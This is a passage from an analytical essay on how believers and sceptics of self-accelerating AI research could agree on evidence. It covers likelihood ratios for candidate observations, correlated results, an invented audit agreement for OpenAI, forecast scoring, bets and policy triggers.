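as long as $h$ is larger than $f$. Imagine an event with a 50% chance under self-acceleration and a 0.05% chance otherwise. Seeing it directly would have a ratio of 1,000. Reading about it from a source with an $h$ of 90% and an $f$ of 20% has a ratio of only 2.7, because nearly all such reports in an input-driven world would be false alarms.

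The best way to raise the limit is to prevent false alarms. An audit that cut $f$ from 20% to 5% would raise the limit from 4.5 to 18, while a source that never missed a real event would raise it only to 5. When a company wants to announce self-acceleration, its failure to do so is stronger evidence than an announcement would be. If the company in the first example had its chance to publish and didn't, the ratio is 10% to 80%, or one-eighth, which should lower a believer's confidence from 90% to 53%.

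Staff surveys have the same weakness. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that they were thinking of earlier research in which people's sense of their productivity didn't match the measurements. If so, $f$ depends heavily on whom the survey asks.

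### Six candidate observations

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each camp gives the probability of each observation, assuming its own view is right. Believers think AI has already made leading companies progress at least 1.5 times as fast, while sceptics think growing inputs explain nearly all of the pace. The last column gives the reply a sceptic would probably make if the observation occurred.

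| Observation | Believers | Sceptics | Ratio | Known by | Main escape route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company says AI writes at least 95% of its code | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | Early 2027 | Writing code was never the slow part |
| In at least three of ten new CRUX-style rounds, the original authors accept the AI's paper | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | Mid-2027 | Writing one paper is easier than directing research |
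| Teams with a hundred times as many AI agents, but the same compute for experiments, make at least twice the progress | 65% | 13% | 5 | Late 2027 | Results on small models don't carry over to large ones |
| Auditors whom both camps trust find that AI has made OpenAI's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast | 60% | 12% | 5 | End of 2027 | OpenAI also ran more experiments |
| OpenAI's loss falls at more than three times its old rate throughout 2027 | 75% | 25% | 3 | Early 2028 | OpenAI bought more chips |
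| OpenAI's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles for a second time | 60% | 15% | 4 | Early 2028 | People found a new training method, as in 2024 |

The share of code that AI writes is the most widely quoted kind of figure, but it has by far the lowest ratio. The trial with extra agents has one of the highest ratios because the experimenters fix the compute, so a sceptic can't attribute the result to new chips.

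The ratios of 3 and 4 in the last two rows should not be multiplied to give 12, which would take a sceptic from 5% to 39%. Both observations concern the same company's models, and a burst of new chips or a good human idea could produce both. Suppose that, if progress is input-driven, there is a 20% chance of such a burst or idea. If one occurs, the loss keeps falling fast 85% of the time and the index pace doubles 55% of the time. Otherwise, the chances are 10% and 5%. These figures average out to the 25% and 15% in the table, but the two observations occur together almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 4% if they were independent.

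To combine the results correctly, each camp has to say how likely the second is once the first has happened:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid\bar H)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\bar H)}$$

If the loss falls fast, the sceptics' probability that the index will double rises from 15% to 39%. If the believers' probability rises from 60% to 70%, a doubling then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The two results together have a ratio of 5.4 instead of 12, which moves the sceptic to 22%.

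Readers who simply count successes can easily miss this. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, showed researchers the results of four experiments on the same theory. The researchers believed the theory more when more of the results were statistically significant. That makes sense for separate experiments, but several good results from OpenAI might all have one cause.

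A better pair would be the audit and the trial with extra agents. New chips at OpenAI couldn't affect a trial that fixes its own compute, so multiplying the two ratios of 5 is closer to correct. Two positive results would take a sceptic from 5% to about 57%, and two negative results would take a believer from 90% to about 62%. In the best combinations, a critic would need a different excuse to explain away each observation.

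### A model agreement

The audit needs the most careful drafting because people would have to interpret private data. The agreement below is invented. It concerns OpenAI because everyone already knows METR's result for Anthropic.

| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Baseline period | Compare the year to October 2027 with the calendar year 2025. Date each model by when most staff could use it. |
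| Index | Use a fixed list of tests, a third of them secret, and one method of fitting the trend. Replace tests only from a reserve list that both camps have approved. |
| Compute accounting | OpenAI reports compute for training, experiments and customers separately. Gains from faster growth in experiments don't count as AI assistance. |
| Method of attribution | Auditors estimate the separate effects of AI, hiring, experiments and new training methods. For one month, randomly chosen teams use the previous model. |
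| Data access | Each camp names two people who read everything the auditors read. If OpenAI withholds anything relevant from them, there is no result. |
| Resolver | Each camp picks an auditor, and those two pick a third. They decide by majority by the end of 2027. |
| Excuses ruled out | Believers can't blame poor tools, and sceptics can't reply that AI did only the easy tasks. The camps check the tools and sort the tasks before the test. |
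| Size of update | Multiply the odds by 5 if AI's effect is at least 1.5 times, by 1 if it is between 1.2 and 1.5 times, and by 0.24 if it is lower. |

OpenAI's first speed-up came in 2024 with reasoning models, so a 2025 baseline starts after it. Fixing the method of fitting the trend matters because METR's alternative analyses for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and critics could otherwise choose whichever suited them. The index also has to stay usable until the end of the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The reserve list should therefore contain tests that seem far too hard today.

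The accounting clause could decide the outcome by itself. For Anthropic, METR's estimate implies a factor of 1.7 from AI alone, or 1.36 with research compute counted separately, as Tadepalli prefers. A threshold of 1.5 lies between them, so the same facts would pass on one accounting and fail on the other. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, can't settle which is right because it gives Anthropic's total spending but not how much went on experiments. The model clause follows Tadepalli, which makes the test harder for believers to pass. They might accept this in return for a result that sceptics couldn't attribute to chips.

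To identify the cause of the speed-up, the auditors would compare teams using the newest model with teams using the previous one, as in METR's pilot. They would avoid comparisons with no AI because METR (2026) found that these deterred some software developers from taking part and led others to hold back tasks they expected AI to speed up. The auditors could also survey staff, if they used Greenblatt's definition and followed METR's advice to Anthropic to survey more people and offer finer choices of answer.

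The access clause is the one a company is most likely to refuse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. They would monitor how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. That would satisfy much of the model clause, but the plan doesn't let sceptics of self-acceleration choose any of the evaluators. If no company agreed to that, the camps could use public observations instead and accept lower ratios. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down, so the agreement should lapse if they do.

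No list of excuses can be complete, so it could help to require anyone who raises a new excuse after the result to propose a test of it that someone could run within six months. Excuses would then be tested, as astronomers tested claims about unseen planets. Registering the plan may not be enough to persuade outsiders. Van den Akker and colleagues found that researchers trusted results less if they suspected the experimenters of *p-hacking*, or trying many analyses until one gave a significant result, but did not trust results more if the study was preregistered. Readers might be more impressed if a known opponent had signed the plan and had access to all the data.

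The size of each update depends on the probabilities the camps give to three possible verdicts. Believers give 60% to an effect of at least 1.5 times, 25% to the middle range and 15% to anything lower. Sceptics give 12%, 25% and 63%. These probabilities are for what the auditors will conclude, so they already allow for the auditors' mistakes. After the highest verdict, a sceptic would go from 5% to 21% and a believer from 90% to 98%. After the lowest, the sceptic would go to about 1% and the believer to 68%. The middle range makes a near miss like 1.97 matter less, although an estimate of 1.49 would still count very differently from 1.51. More ranges would reduce this difference further, but the camps would have to negotiate a probability for each.

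### Holding people to their word

One objection is that nobody can force a person to believe something. A sceptic might promise to move to 21%, see the result and stay at 5%. Keeping the promise would even be irrational if, for example, someone discovered that OpenAI had trained on the secret tests.

People do make such promises in public. The full title of Greenblatt's article ends "I would radically shorten my timelines". But Greenblatt thought the condition, a fourfold uplift, was very unlikely to be met, and the promise is useful only if people can agree on whether it has been.

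Public scoring penalises people for bad forecasts, whatever they later say they believe. In the model agreement, the believer gives the highest verdict a 55% chance and the sceptic gives it 14%, after each allows for being wrong about self-acceleration. A nervous sceptic might announce 40% instead, to make that verdict less embarrassing. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and a lower score is better. If the verdict doesn't come, which the sceptic privately thinks much more likely, the sceptic scores 0.16 instead of 0.02. Over many questions, insincere forecasts worsen a person's score, but scoring works less well for someone who makes only one forecast.

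The two sides can bet on the same forecasts. Suppose the believer pays the sceptic $35 for a contract that returns $100 if the auditors give the highest verdict. Each expects to gain about $20. A believer who thinks money will soon be useless might refuse, but the sceptic could instead pay first and get back a larger sum later if the verdict doesn't come. A bet still settles only what the auditors conclude, so the loser can pay and keep the same view of self-acceleration.

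Policy triggers avoid the problem because they commit people to actions instead of beliefs. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent if AI progress is self-accelerating. It is then worth taking for anyone who puts the probability of self-acceleration above 10%. The believer already wants it, and the sceptic, who doesn't at 5%, would at 21%, while still thinking that self-acceleration is probably not happening. Both can therefore agree now to take the precaution if the auditors give the highest verdict.

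Anthropic's threshold is a trigger of this kind, but its weakness is that the company wrote it, interprets it and can change it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an earlier rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new version was designed to be flexible. Competition also limits what a single company will promise. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A trigger would be harder to escape if it covered several companies, a law or contract fixed its wording, and someone outside those companies decided when it applied.
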